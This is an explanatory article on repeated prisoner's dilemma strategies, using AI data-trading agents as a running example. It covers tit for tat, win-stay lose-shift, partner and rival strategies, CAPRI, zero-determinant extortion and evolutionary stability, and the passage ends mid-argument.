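# Can fixed behavioural strategies resist exploitation by AI agents in repeated games?

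## The repeated game and three ways a fixed strategy can fail

An AI agent that buys, sells or negotiates for its owner will often deal with the same counterpart many times. Suppose one developer's agent buys cleaned data every day from another developer's agent. Each day the seller can deliver sound data or pad the file with junk, and the buyer can pay in full or withhold part of the price on a pretext. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The buyer follows a fixed rule: deal honestly on the first day, and after that deal honestly only if the seller did so the day before. The seller's developer may install any program and may well have read the buyer's rule, so the buyer's developer needs to know whether some program could profit from that knowledge. If many developers copy whichever agents earn most, a rule that resists exploitation by each counterpart separately may still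 drop out of use over time.

### The game and its length

Game theorists model such dealings with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect, and four payoffs describe what either of them can earn:

| | the other cooperates | the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Authors usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating in every round than by taking turns defecting. The numbers in the table, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, satisfy both conditions.

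In a single round, defection is the better choice whatever the other player does. It earns 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Real players sometimes cooperate anyway. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) describes how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher asked colleagues at the RAND corporation in the 1950s to play several rounds of such a game, and saw them grow more cooperative over time. John Nash objected that this didn't test the prisoner's dilemma, because the colleagues were playing a *repeated* prisoner's dilemma. Repetition matters because each player can reward or punish the other's choices in later rounds.

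How the match ends also matters. If both players know that round 100 is the last, nothing they do in it can have later consequences, so both defect. Then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that this argument requires each player to know a lot about the other's rationality, and that people in long matches of known length behave much as they do in matches with no set end, except in the final few rounds. The argument is still valid given its assumptions, and some philosophers have extended it to matches where the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds.

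Theorists therefore usually leave the end open. After each round another one follows with continuation probability δ, so a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average: two rounds at δ = 0.5, ten at δ = 0.9. To compare matches of different expected length they use an average payoff per round. If strategy i earns π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on in successive rounds against strategy j, its average is

V(i, j) = (1 − δ)(π₁ + δπ₂ + δ²π₃ + …).

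Two players who always cooperate average 3 by this measure at any δ, and two who always defect average 1.

### Six strategies

A strategy for the repeated game specifies an action, or a probability of each action, for every possible history of play. A *fixed* strategy does not itself change, although it may respond to the opponent, as the data buyer's rule does.

Always cooperate (ALLC) and always defect (ALLD) ignore the opponent's moves. Tit for tat (TFT), the buyer's rule, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. GRIM cooperates until the opponent first defects, then defects for good. Generous tit for tat (GTFT) is TFT except that it forgives a defection with probability q. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) starts by cooperating, repeats its own last move after earning T or R, and switches after earning P or S. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*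 (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) calls this strategy Pavlov and reports its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

All six strategies need to remember only the previous round. A memory-one strategy of this kind is defined by five probabilities of cooperating, (p₀; p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD). The first applies in round one, and the others apply after each possible outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move written first. WSLS is (1; 1, 0, 0, 1). It cooperates in round one and after any round in which both players made the same move, and it defects after any round in which their moves differed.

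The next table lists all six in this notation, with the expected totals for a whole match at δ = 0.9. GTFT here forgives one defection in five.

| Strategy | Memory-one form | Earns against its own copy | Earns against ALLD | ALLD earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| ALLD | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| TFT | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) | 30 | 9 | 14 |
| GRIM | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | 30 | 9 | 14 |
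| WSLS | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) | 30 | 4.7 | 31.1 |
| GTFT | (1; 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2) | 30 | 7.2 | 21.2 |

### Being outscored and being held down

"Exploitation" can mean at least three things, and a rule may be nearly immune to one while remaining vulnerable to another. An opponent may *outscore* the rule by earning more than it does in the same match. An opponent may *hold it down* to less than it would earn against a copy of itself. Or other rules may *displace* it from a population in which it was once common. ALLD does all three to ALLC. It beats ALLC 50 to 0, deprives it of the 30 it would have earned against a copy, and spreads through any population of ALLC players, as the stability conditions below show.

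TFT loses to ALLD as well, but only by 14 to 9, and the margin never grows. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, proved that no opponent can finish a match of any length ahead of TFT by more than the largest payoff gap in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma that gap is T − S, or 5 points. The bound holds even against an opponent who knows the rule and plans indefinitely far ahead. To gain 5 points on TFT, the opponent must defect while TFT cooperates. TFT then defects, and the opponent can only bring it back to cooperation by cooperating while TFT defects, which loses the 5-point lead. WSLS has no such bound. Against ALLD it returns to cooperation every second round and falls another 5 points behind each time.

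However, a narrow defeat can hide a large loss. TFT trails ALLD by only 5 points, but it earns 21 points less than it would have with another TFT player. An opponent who defects forever holds any strategy to at most P per round, and no rule can stop an opponent who cares only about doing that. But a rule can make defection leave the opponent worse off too. Martin Nowak, quoted in *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018), describes a kind of strategy against which the other side sometimes comes out ahead but always earns less than it would have by cooperating fully. TFT does well by that standard at δ = 0.9, since ALLD earns 14 against it and could have earned 30 by cooperating. ALLC does terribly, because ALLD earns more against it by defecting than it would by cooperating.

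WSLS also fails, though narrowly, as ALLD earns 31.1 against it. More rounds do not help, because Hilbe and colleagues show that WSLS prevents every opponent from profiting only if δ exceeds both (T − R)/(R − P) and (T − R)/(T − S). At payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0, the first fraction equals 1, which δ cannot exceed. Whether a strategy resists exploitation depends on the payoffs, however. At 3, 2, 0, −1, the same fraction is 1/2, and WSLS is safe for any δ above that.

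For TFT, one can calculate exactly how likely another round must be. TFT's next move depends only on the opponent's last move, so the opponent is always in one of two situations, with TFT about to either cooperate or defect. At least one best reply always makes the same move in the same situation, which leaves three candidates: always cooperating, always defecting, or alternating between defecting and cooperating.

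Cooperating throughout brings R = 3 per round. Defecting throughout brings T once and P ever after, an average of

(1 − δ)T + δP = 5 − 4δ,

which does not exceed 3 as long as δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2. Alternating brings T, then S while TFT retaliates, then T again. The average is

(T + δS)/(1 + δ) = 5/(1 + δ),

and this does not exceed 3 as long as δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

At these payoffs, the alternating defector is therefore the harder test. At δ = 0.6, when a game lasts two and a half rounds on average, ALLD would earn only 2.6 per round against TFT, but an alternating defector would earn 3.125, more than the 3 it could get by cooperating. A developer who tested TFT only against ALLD would wrongly conclude that it resists exploitation. GRIM never cooperates again after a defection, so the alternating defector can't exploit it a second time, and GRIM's threshold is δ = 1/2.

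### Being displaced

Nothing so far involves more than two players. To ask whether a rule can lose its place one needs a population, and the simplest one is very large, with members who meet in random pairs. Nearly everyone uses a strategy i, the *resident*, and a small share ε uses another strategy j, the *mutant*. (What a population and a mutation would correspond to among deployed AI agents is a separate matter.) Residents then earn

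(1 − ε)V(i, i) + εV(i, j)

on average, and mutants earn

(1 − ε)V(j, i) + εV(j, j).

While the mutant is rare, almost everyone's opponent is a resident, so the first term of each line determines who earns more. The second terms matter only if the first are equal. If the mutant earns more than the resident, it spreads, which theorists call *invasion*. If it earns exactly the same, it is a *neutral mutant* and can become more common only by chance.

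Three standard conditions follow from the comparison, each stricter than the one before:

- i is a *Nash equilibrium strategy* if V(i, i) ≥ V(j, i) for every j. No one can gain by switching away from i when the opponent plays i.
- i is *neutrally stable* if, for every j, either V(i, i) > V(j, i), or V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) ≥ V(j, j).
- i is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS) if, for every j other than i, either V(i, i) > V(j, i), or V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) > V(j, j).

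An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) drives out any sufficiently rare mutant, whereas a neutrally stable strategy is only guaranteed to do at least as well as such a mutant. The idea of an ESS goes back to a 1973 paper on animal conflict by John Maynard Smith and George Price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea.

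ALLC does not meet the Nash condition, because V(ALLD, ALLC) = 5 and V(ALLC, ALLC) = 3. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, TFT meets it whenever δ is at least 2/3, by the calculation above. But TFT is vulnerable to ALLC. An ALLC player among TFT players cooperates in every round and so does everyone it meets, so all four payoffs in the ESS condition equal 3 and both comparisons are ties. TFT is therefore neutrally stable but not an ESS, and selection does not prevent ALLC from becoming common by chance. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that once ALLC has a large enough share, ALLD can exploit it and take over the population, even though ALLD does not profit from defecting against TFT and could not have invaded a population of TFT players alone.

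To follow such changes over time, theorists often use the *replicator dynamics*, a model of a very large population in which a strategy's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. Write xᵢ for the share of strategy i, fᵢ for its average payoff against the current mix of opponents, and F for the average payoff in the whole population. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F).

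In a population of only TFT and ALLD players, with δ = 0.9 and a share x playing TFT, a TFT player averages 3x + 0.9(1 − x) and an ALLD player averages 1.4x + (1 − x). TFT does better when x exceeds 1/17, or about 6%, and dies out below that share. Each strategy can therefore repel the other when the other is rare enough, and which one prevails depends on the population's history, though TFT can withstand a far larger share of invaders than ALLD can.

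Under the replicator equation, a population at an ESS returns to it after a small disturbance. A population at a neutrally stable strategy stays nearby but need not return, so further changes can accumulate. The equation contains no chance events, so on its own it never takes ALLC from a small share to a large one in a population of TFT players. That increase requires a finite population, where chance also affects each strategy's share.

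The Nash test is easy to pass. The *folk theorem* states that, if δ is high enough, players can reach any feasible pair of average payoffs in a Nash equilibrium as long as each of them gets at least P. Permanent defection, which gives each player 1, is one such equilibrium. Full cooperation, which gives each player 3, is another, and there are infinitely many with intermediate amounts of cooperation.

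### Axelrod's tournaments and the claim that tit for tat is stable

Because no theory showed how to choose among so many equilibria, Axelrod turned to experiment. He invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated game and ran each one against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The simplest of the 14 entries, Anatol Rapoport's TFT, had the highest average score. Axelrod published the results and called for new entries. TFT also won the second tournament, which drew 63 entries from people who knew what had won the first.

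TFT succeeded without winning a single match, as Hilbe and colleagues observe. It never defects first and never defects more often than its opponent, so it can at best draw. But a tournament adds up payoffs over all matches, and TFT earned 3 points a round against strategies that cooperated while losing only narrowly to the rest. Axelrod credited its success to four traits: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it resumes cooperation as soon as the opponent does, and its behaviour is easy to understand.

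A tournament score is the quantity fᵢ from the replicator equation for a population in which every entry has an equal share, so it depends on who else entered. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving Fortran code of all 63 entries and reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the original match lengths, one of which they had to infer. TFT won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant of TFT, which checks every 25 rounds whether the opponent looks random or hostile, won 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so a different draw of random numbers could have produced a different winner.

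The field also suited TFT. Entrants had seen it win, and many had written programs that cooperated with it, so players cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues added one outside strategy at a time, TFT still won about 85% of the resulting tournaments. When they put the original entries into a field of 272 strategies, however, machine-trained programs took most of the top places, and the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Borufsen's program also finished ahead of TFT among the original 63 when each move had a 1% chance of going wrong. The tournaments are good evidence that a simple responsive rule can do very well among mostly cooperative opponents, but much weaker evidence about a population whose membership changes in response to the scores.

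In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued that TFT is evolutionarily stable when players are likely enough to meet again, and the conclusion became widely known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* defines what Axelrod called "collective stability" as the condition V(i, i) ≥ V(j, i) for every j. This is the Nash condition, which TFT satisfies at a sufficiently high δ and ALLD satisfies at every δ. TFT fails Maynard Smith's stricter condition because of ALLC, a gap that Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) went further in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, arguing that no deterministic strategy is evolutionarily stable in this game. In their view, this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about reciprocity.

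In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, the political scientists Bendor and Swistak (1997) found that part of Axelrod's evolutionary account is false. They also found that his main intuition, that retaliatory and conditionally cooperative strategies have some advantage over others, is correct in one specific sense.

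## What a fixed strategy can guarantee against a single opponent

Suppose the data buyer and the seller expect to trade for thousands of days, and we ignore the rest of the market. The buyer's developer might want to guarantee either that no seller ends up ahead of the buyer, or that no seller earns more by cheating than by always dealing honestly. Among rules that depend only on what happened the previous day, those that provide one guarantee mostly don't provide the other.

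### Partners and rivals

A *rival* is a strategy that no opponent ever outscores. A *partner* cooperates fully with its own copy and never lets an opponent earn more than R, so an opponent who cares only about its own payoff can do no better than to cooperate. ALLD is a rival but not a partner. GTFT that forgives one defection in five is a partner but not a rival, because ALLD averages 1.8 against it in a very long match while GTFT averages 0.8. An opponent that cooperated instead would average 3.

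Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, worked out exactly which memory-one strategies belong to each class at any continuation probability. Their definition of a partner is slightly stricter because it also requires that an opponent who earns R leave the partner with R. This matters only at the boundary. At δ = 2/3, an alternating defector gains nothing against TFT, earning exactly 3, but TFT gets only 2. Ethan Akin had earlier characterised partners for endless matches, calling them "good strategies".

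A strategy that opens with cooperation and continues it after mutual cooperation is a partner in the strict sense if and only if

δ(T − R)p_DD + (1 − δ)(T − R) < δ(R − P)(1 − p_CD) and

δ(T − R)p_DC + (1 − δ)(T − R) < δ(R − S)(1 − p_CD).

The left sides grow with the temptation to defect and with how likely the strategy is to resume cooperation after its own defection, while the right sides grow with how likely it is to retaliate. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ close to 1, the conditions reduce to p_DD < 1 − p_CD and p_DC < 1.5(1 − p_CD). GTFT must therefore forgive fewer than one in three defections.

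Hilbe and colleagues also show that two test opponents are enough to check any such rule. One is ALLD. The other defects in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperates. If neither can earn R, no opponent can profit from defecting, however much it remembers. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) has since characterised the partners among strategies that react to the opponent's last n moves. These partners also withstand opponents with longer memories.

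A memory-one strategy is a rival if and only if p₀ = p_DD = 0 and δ(p_CD + p_DC) ≤ 1. Because p₀ must be 0, no strategy can be both a rival and a partner as long as the match might end. A partner never defects first, but a rival must defect in the first round, because otherwise ALLD would gain a 5-point lead in that round and never lose it.

But a 5-point deficit matters little in a long match. Over 1,000 rounds it averages 0.005 points a round, and in the limit of an endless match the average is zero. TFT never falls more than 5 points behind, and GRIM concedes 5 points once and then defects for good, so both are rivals in that limit. They are also partners. Since 2R > T + S, the two players' averages cannot add up to more than 2R, so an opponent who is not ahead cannot average more than R. Any rival that fully cooperates with its own copy is therefore a partner.

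### Why errors force a choice

All this assumes that players make the moves they intend. But a seller who means to deliver sound data may occasionally deliver junk because of a faulty export. After one such accident, two TFT players take turns retaliating until another accident interrupts them. If errors turn cooperation into defection as often as the reverse, the pair spends equal time in all four outcomes and averages 2.25 rather than 3, no matter how rare the errors are. Two GRIM players do worse, averaging about 1, because one accident ends cooperation almost permanently.

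No other memory-one rival avoids the problem. Take two copies just after one of them has defected by mistake. The victim cooperates next with probability p_CD and the culprit with probability p_DC. They return to mutual cooperation with probability p_CD·p_DC, and they fall into mutual defection with probability

(1 − p_CD)(1 − p_DC) = p_CD·p_DC + 1 − (p_CD + p_DC).

In an endless match, a rival strategy must have p_CD + p_DC ≤ 1 and p_DD = 0. The first condition means that when two copies play each other and one errs, they are at least as likely to move to mutual defection as to return to mutual cooperation. The second keeps them in mutual defection until one errs again. Two copies therefore can't spend most of their time cooperating.

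A strategy can't easily be both a partner and a rival, because a partner has to forgive accidental defections, a rival has to retaliate against deliberate ones, and the two look the same to the player responding to them. WSLS and GTFT recover quickly from accidents, but opponents can outscore them. No opponent can outscore ALLD, but two copies of it score only 1 each.

### Friendly rivals

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a deterministic strategy a friendly rival if it restores cooperation with its own copy when errors are rare and no opponent can outscore it. No strategy that remembers only one round qualifies, but some with longer memories do, because they can look at what the opponent does after a defection. Of the 65,536 strategies that remember two rounds, 7,639 cooperate reliably with themselves and 2,144 cannot be outscored, but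 only eight do both. A supercomputer search of the roughly 18 quintillion strategies that remember three rounds found about 7 trillion friendly rivals, or about one in 2.6 million.

There are too many strategies that remember three rounds to play them all against one another, so Murase and Baek treated the 64 possible three-round histories as points on a graph, with arrows for the moves that a strategy allows. They then looked for loops in which the opponent exploits the strategy more often than the strategy exploits the opponent. If the graph has no such loop, no opponent can keep increasing its lead over the strategy. The same check can cover a whole family of strategies.

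They concentrate on one friendly rival that they can describe in words. They name it CAPRI after its five rules:

1. Cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, by cooperating while the other player retaliates.
3. Punish a defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during a spell of mutual defection.
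5. In all other cases, defect.

Suppose two CAPRI players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the other player defects while the first cooperates, and after that both cooperate. Each earns 5 points over those two rounds instead of 6. If an opponent defects on purpose and then defects again instead of accepting the punishment, the fifth rule applies and CAPRI stops cooperating. CAPRI needs three rounds of memory for this because an opponent could repeatedly exploit a two-round version of the same recovery.

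CAPRI works for any payoffs that satisfy R > P, T > S and 2R > T + S. Its user can also publish it, because an opponent who has read it still cannot finish ahead and does best by adopting it too. The data buyer therefore need not worry about a seller who knows the rule, provided that the match has no foreseeable end and errors are very rare, as the proof assumes. In a match of ten rounds, any strategy that opens with cooperation can still lose by 5 points.

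### Enforcing a line between the two payoffs

Rival strategies ensure that the opponent does not finish ahead. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a memory-one strategy can go further and force the two players' average payoffs onto a straight line that its user chooses, whatever the opponent does.

The players are X and Y. X uses the probabilities p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, and Y uses q_CC, q_CD, q_DC and q_DD, where each player's own move comes first in the subscript, as before. Each round ends in CC, CD, DC or DD, written with X's move first. The chances for the next round depend only on which of these four outcomes has just occurred, so the sequence of outcomes is a Markov chain. After CD, for example, X cooperates with probability p_CD. Y sees the same round as DC and cooperates with probability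 q_DC, so the probability that CC comes next is p_CD·q_DC.

Let M be the 4 × 4 matrix of these transition probabilities, and let v = (v_CC, v_CD, v_DC, v_DD) be the share of rounds that a long match spends in each outcome. Another round leaves these shares unchanged, so vM = v, or v(M − I) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. Hence M − I has determinant zero. By Cramer's rule, each entry of v is then, up to a common factor and alternating signs, the determinant of the 3 × 3 matrix formed by taking the first three columns of M − I and deleting the row for that outcome.

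The same small determinants appear when one expands a 4 × 4 determinant along its last column. So for any four numbers f, one for each outcome, the weighted sum v·f is proportional to the determinant of a matrix with f as its last column and the first three columns of M − I beside it. Adding the first column to the second and to the third leaves a determinant unchanged and gives this matrix:

| Outcome | Mixed | X only | Y only | f |
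|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p_CC·q_CC − 1 | p_CC − 1 | q_CC − 1 | f_CC |
| CD | p_CD·q_DC | p_CD − 1 | q_DC | f_CD |
| DC | p_DC·q_CD | p_DC | q_CD − 1 | f_DC |
| DD | p_DD·q_DD | p_DD | q_DD | f_DD |

X controls the second column completely. Now let f be a combination of the payoffs, α times X's payoff plus β times Y's payoff plus a constant γ. If X chooses its probabilities so that the second column equals f, the matrix has two identical columns and its determinant is zero. Y can change only the first and third columns, which makes no difference. The average payoffs s_X and s_Y must therefore satisfy

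αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0.

This gives *zero-determinant strategies* their name. X cannot enforce every line, because it must choose α, β and γ so that all four numbers lie between 0 and 1. For example, it can fix Y's average payoff anywhere between P and R, but it cannot fix its own.

A shorter argument, which Hilbe and colleagues trace to Akin, leads to the same place. X can switch from cooperating to defecting only as often as it switches back, give or take once. Over a long match this means

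(1 − p_CC)v_CC + (1 − p_CD)v_CD = p_DC·v_DC + p_DD·v_DD.

The equation holds for any strategy Y uses, so a longer memory does not help Y escape the line. The method also does not require an endless match. Hilbe and colleagues prove that X can enforce the same kinds of line when δ is below 1 but high enough, except that X can no longer enforce exactly equal payoffs, as TFT does in an endless match.

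### Extortion at χ = 3

Press and Dyson drew most attention with lines that pass through the point of mutual defection:

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P), with χ > 1.

X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is then always χ times Y's gain. To enforce the line, X sets the second column of the matrix equal to a small positive number φ times (X's payoff − P) − χ(Y's payoff − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0 and χ = 3, the four entries are −4φ, −13φ, 7φ and 0. No probability may fall below zero, so φ can be at most 1/13. Press and Dyson take half of that, 1/26, which gives

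p_CC = 11/13, p_CD = 1/2, p_DC = 7/26, p_DD = 0.

If Y always cooperates, play moves between CC and DC. It leaves CC with probability 2/13 and DC with probability 7/26, so the match spends 7/11 of its rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. X's gain over 1 is three times Y's, as the line requires.

The same strategy earns much less from opponents who do not give in:

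| Opponent | Extortioner averages | Opponent averages |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| WSLS | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD | 1 | 1 |
| its own copy | 1 | 1 |

If X never changes its strategy, Y's best reply is unconditional cooperation, because Y can raise its own average only by raising X's three times as fast. In Press and Dyson's simulations, an opponent that kept making small changes that raised its own average ended up cooperating unconditionally. An opponent who suspects that X might relent can instead refuse to cooperate, which holds both players to an average of 1. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. As χ grows, X's best average approaches 13/3, but Y's approaches 1, so Y's incentive to cooperate disappears.

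The last row of the table follows from the two lines alone. Each player's gain over 1 must be three times the other's, so each gain must equal nine times itself, which is possible only if both gains are zero.

### Winning every match and still disappearing

That 1 is what undoes extortion in a population, where a successful strategy increasingly meets itself. A *generous* zero-determinant strategy shows the contrast. It enforces a line through mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection:

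s_X − R = χ(s_Y − R), with χ > 1.

Whenever the pair falls short of full cooperation, the generous player loses more than its opponent. One generous strategy with χ = 1.5 is (1; 1, 0.4, 0.65, 0.1). It averages 0.86 against ALLD, which averages 1.57, but two generous players get 3 each.

When this strategy meets the χ = 3 extortioner, both lines apply, and they cross where the extortioner averages 1.86 and the generous player 1.29. The extortioner wins every such match, but in a large population with any mixture of the two, generous players earn more on average and the extortioners die out. Against a generous opponent, a generous player earns 3 and an extortioner earns 1.86. Against an extortioner, a generous player earns 1.29 and another extortioner earns 1.

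The argument fails only when the population is very small. With one player of each kind, the extortioner outscores the generous player in their only match. With four players, a lone generous player earns exactly as much as each of the three extortioners, and with five or more players it earns more.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) show that an extortioner is not an evolutionarily stable strategy for any finite χ, because it earns only P, the mutual-defection payoff, against its own copy, while other strategies can earn more than P against it. Their simulations use a related strategy that holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2. It beats win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) by about 2.45 to 2 in each match, but WSLS players earn 3 among themselves and drove it to extinction from every starting mixture,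 both in the replicator equation and among 1,024 simulated agents.

The outcome changes if the strategy can recognise copies of itself. Adami and Hintze gave it a tag, so that it cooperates with tagged copies and holds everyone else to a payoff of 2. It can then resist ALLD, and displaces it after reaching more than 20% of the population. Against defectors that also cooperate only with one another, that threshold rises to 69%. Opponents could also copy the tag, so Adami and Hintze expect any advantage from recognition to be short-lived.

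Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which zero-determinant strategies last in a population of N members. They call a strategy robust if no single mutant has more than a 1/N chance of taking over, which is the chance that a neutral mutant has. When payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, the robust zero-determinant strategies are exactly the generous ones with

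1 < χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The paper's χ is the inverse of the one used here. The upper limit on χ is 1.73 in a population of 10 and 1.97 in a population of 100, and it never reaches 2. A generous player can therefore withstand losing somewhat more than its opponent, but not twice as much. In any population larger than 2, selection also favours some generous strategy over every zero-determinant strategy that does not fully cooperate with a copy of itself, including extortioners.

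They then let populations evolve across all memory-one strategies. All but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance. Being a partner did not guarantee that a strategy was robust. They studied the donation game, in which a player who cooperates gives up some payoff to give the other player a larger benefit. WSLS is a partner in this game, but they found a strategy that selection favours over it.

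### Games whose payoffs change

The stakes of a data contract usually change from day to day. In a *stochastic game*, the payoffs depend on a state, such as the current demand for data, and the state may change from round to round, possibly in response to what the players do. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends the enforcement of payoff lines to such games.

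Their theorem replaces a goal for the whole match with a condition on neighbouring rounds. Let Φ be the combination α times X's payoff plus β times Y's payoff plus γ in a single round. X needs a function ψ of the current state and its own current action such that, for every state and every pair of actions,

Φ = ψ(this round) − δ·E[ψ(next round)] − (1 − δ)·E[ψ(round one)],

where E stands for the expected value. Weight each round by its chance of occurring and add up the rounds. Every "next round" term then cancels the "this round" term that follows it, the last term cancels what remains, and αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0 for any opponent.

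The simplest case is X playing TFT in an endless match. Here ψ is 5 when X defects and 0 when it cooperates. If X defects while Y cooperates, X goes 5 points ahead, but X then cooperates in the next round, so Y can erase the lead by defecting.

An agent can use the theorem without knowing the opponent's strategy, but it must know a good deal about the game. In the version that McAvoy and colleagues apply, the agent observes the previous and current states and both players' previous actions. It also needs δ, *both* players' payoffs in every state, and either the rules by which states change or enough play to learn from. In commerce, the other side's payoffs are probably the hardest of these to know, since a buyer seldom knows how much the seller would gain by cheating.

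McAvoy and colleagues trained neural networks to find both the strategy and ψ from experience. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0 and δ = 0.99, an agent that aimed for equal payoffs and met 100 random opponents in turn learned a strategy close to TFT. The method also worked in a two-state game in which a red and a blue player can pick up coins of either colour, and taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player.

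McAvoy and colleagues show that no strategy can enforce one particular generous line in a game with two levels of cooperation. When they trained a strategy towards that line anyway, a selfish opponent still did best against the resulting strategy by cooperating at the more efficient level. They tested only small games, and in most of their examples the opponent did not learn.

### What good design can rule out

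The next table shows how each strategy fares in an endless match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Only the last column allows for rare errors.

| Strategy | Can an opponent finish ahead? | Most an opponent can average | Two copies average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | yes | 5 | 3 |
| ALLD | no | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | no | 3 | 2.25 |
| GRIM | no | 3 | 1 |
| WSLS | yes | 3 | 3 |
| GTFT (forgives 1 in 5) | yes | 3 | 3 |
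| Extortionate, χ = 3 | no | 1.91 | 1 |
| Generous, χ = 1.5 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| CAPRI | no | 3 | 3 |

A fixed strategy can fail in three ways, and a developer can fully rule out only one of them, which is being outscored by the opponent. ALLD rules this out in a match of any length, and CAPRI rules it out in a very long match without giving up cooperation.

An opponent that always defects (ALLD) can still keep any cooperative strategy's payoff low, and the strategy can only make this unprofitable for the opponent. If the seller cheats CAPRI forever, the seller and the buyer each lose 2 points a round. This protects the buyer well if the seller wants money, but not if the seller wants the buyer to fail.

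Whether a strategy is displaced depends on what the rest of the population plays, so no property of a single match can rule out displacement. Friendly rivals come closest to preventing it. Murase and Baek prove that in a population of N players, a single mutant has at most a 1/N chance of replacing a friendly rival strategy, for any N and however strongly payoffs affect imitation. But a neutral mutant has exactly that chance, as ALLC does among TFT players when nobody errs.

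## How other strategies displace a rule that no single rival can beat

At δ = 0.9 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no strategy earns more against tit for tat (TFT), the data buyer's rule, than TFT itself does. Suppose nearly every agent in the data market uses TFT, and one developer releases an agent without the code for retaliation. Nobody in this market cheats, so the new agent earns exactly what the others earn. The missing code matters only once someone cheats, and by then agents without it may be common.

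### Twins of the resident strategy

Two copies of a deterministic strategy always play the same sequence of moves against each other. The strategy also specifies a reply to every other possible history, but players who meet only copies of themselves never use those replies. A strategy is a *twin* of the resident if it differs from the resident only in these unused replies. ALLC and tit for two tats (TF2T), which retaliates only after two defections in a row, are both twins of TFT.

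A strategy that has a twin cannot be an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), because the resident and its twin earn the same in all four pairings, as TFT and ALLC do. Every deterministic strategy has twins as long as a second round is possible. Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, credit this general result to Selten and Hammerstein.

One might reply that this is only a matter of definition. If the twins always act alike, a population that changes from one to the other has not changed in any way that matters. Boyd and Lorberbaum proved something that this reply does not answer. Their condition for stability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, allows ties but also takes other mutants into account. For every j, a stable strategy i must satisfy either

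V(i, i) > V(j, i), or

V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, k) ≥ V(j, k) for every third strategy k.

Harmless twins would pass this test. The theorem states that every deterministic strategy has a twin that does better against some third strategy, provided that δ is high enough. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of the early literature, gives the exact condition as

δ > min[(T − R)/(T − P), (P − S)/(R − S)].

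With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two fractions are 1/2 and 1/3, so the theorem applies whenever δ exceeds 1/3, which means that matches last more than one and a half rounds on average.

### Why every deterministic strategy fails the test

The following argument leads to the same threshold. Any deterministic resident has a fixed reply in round two to an opponent whose first move differs from a copy's. No copy ever triggers this reply.

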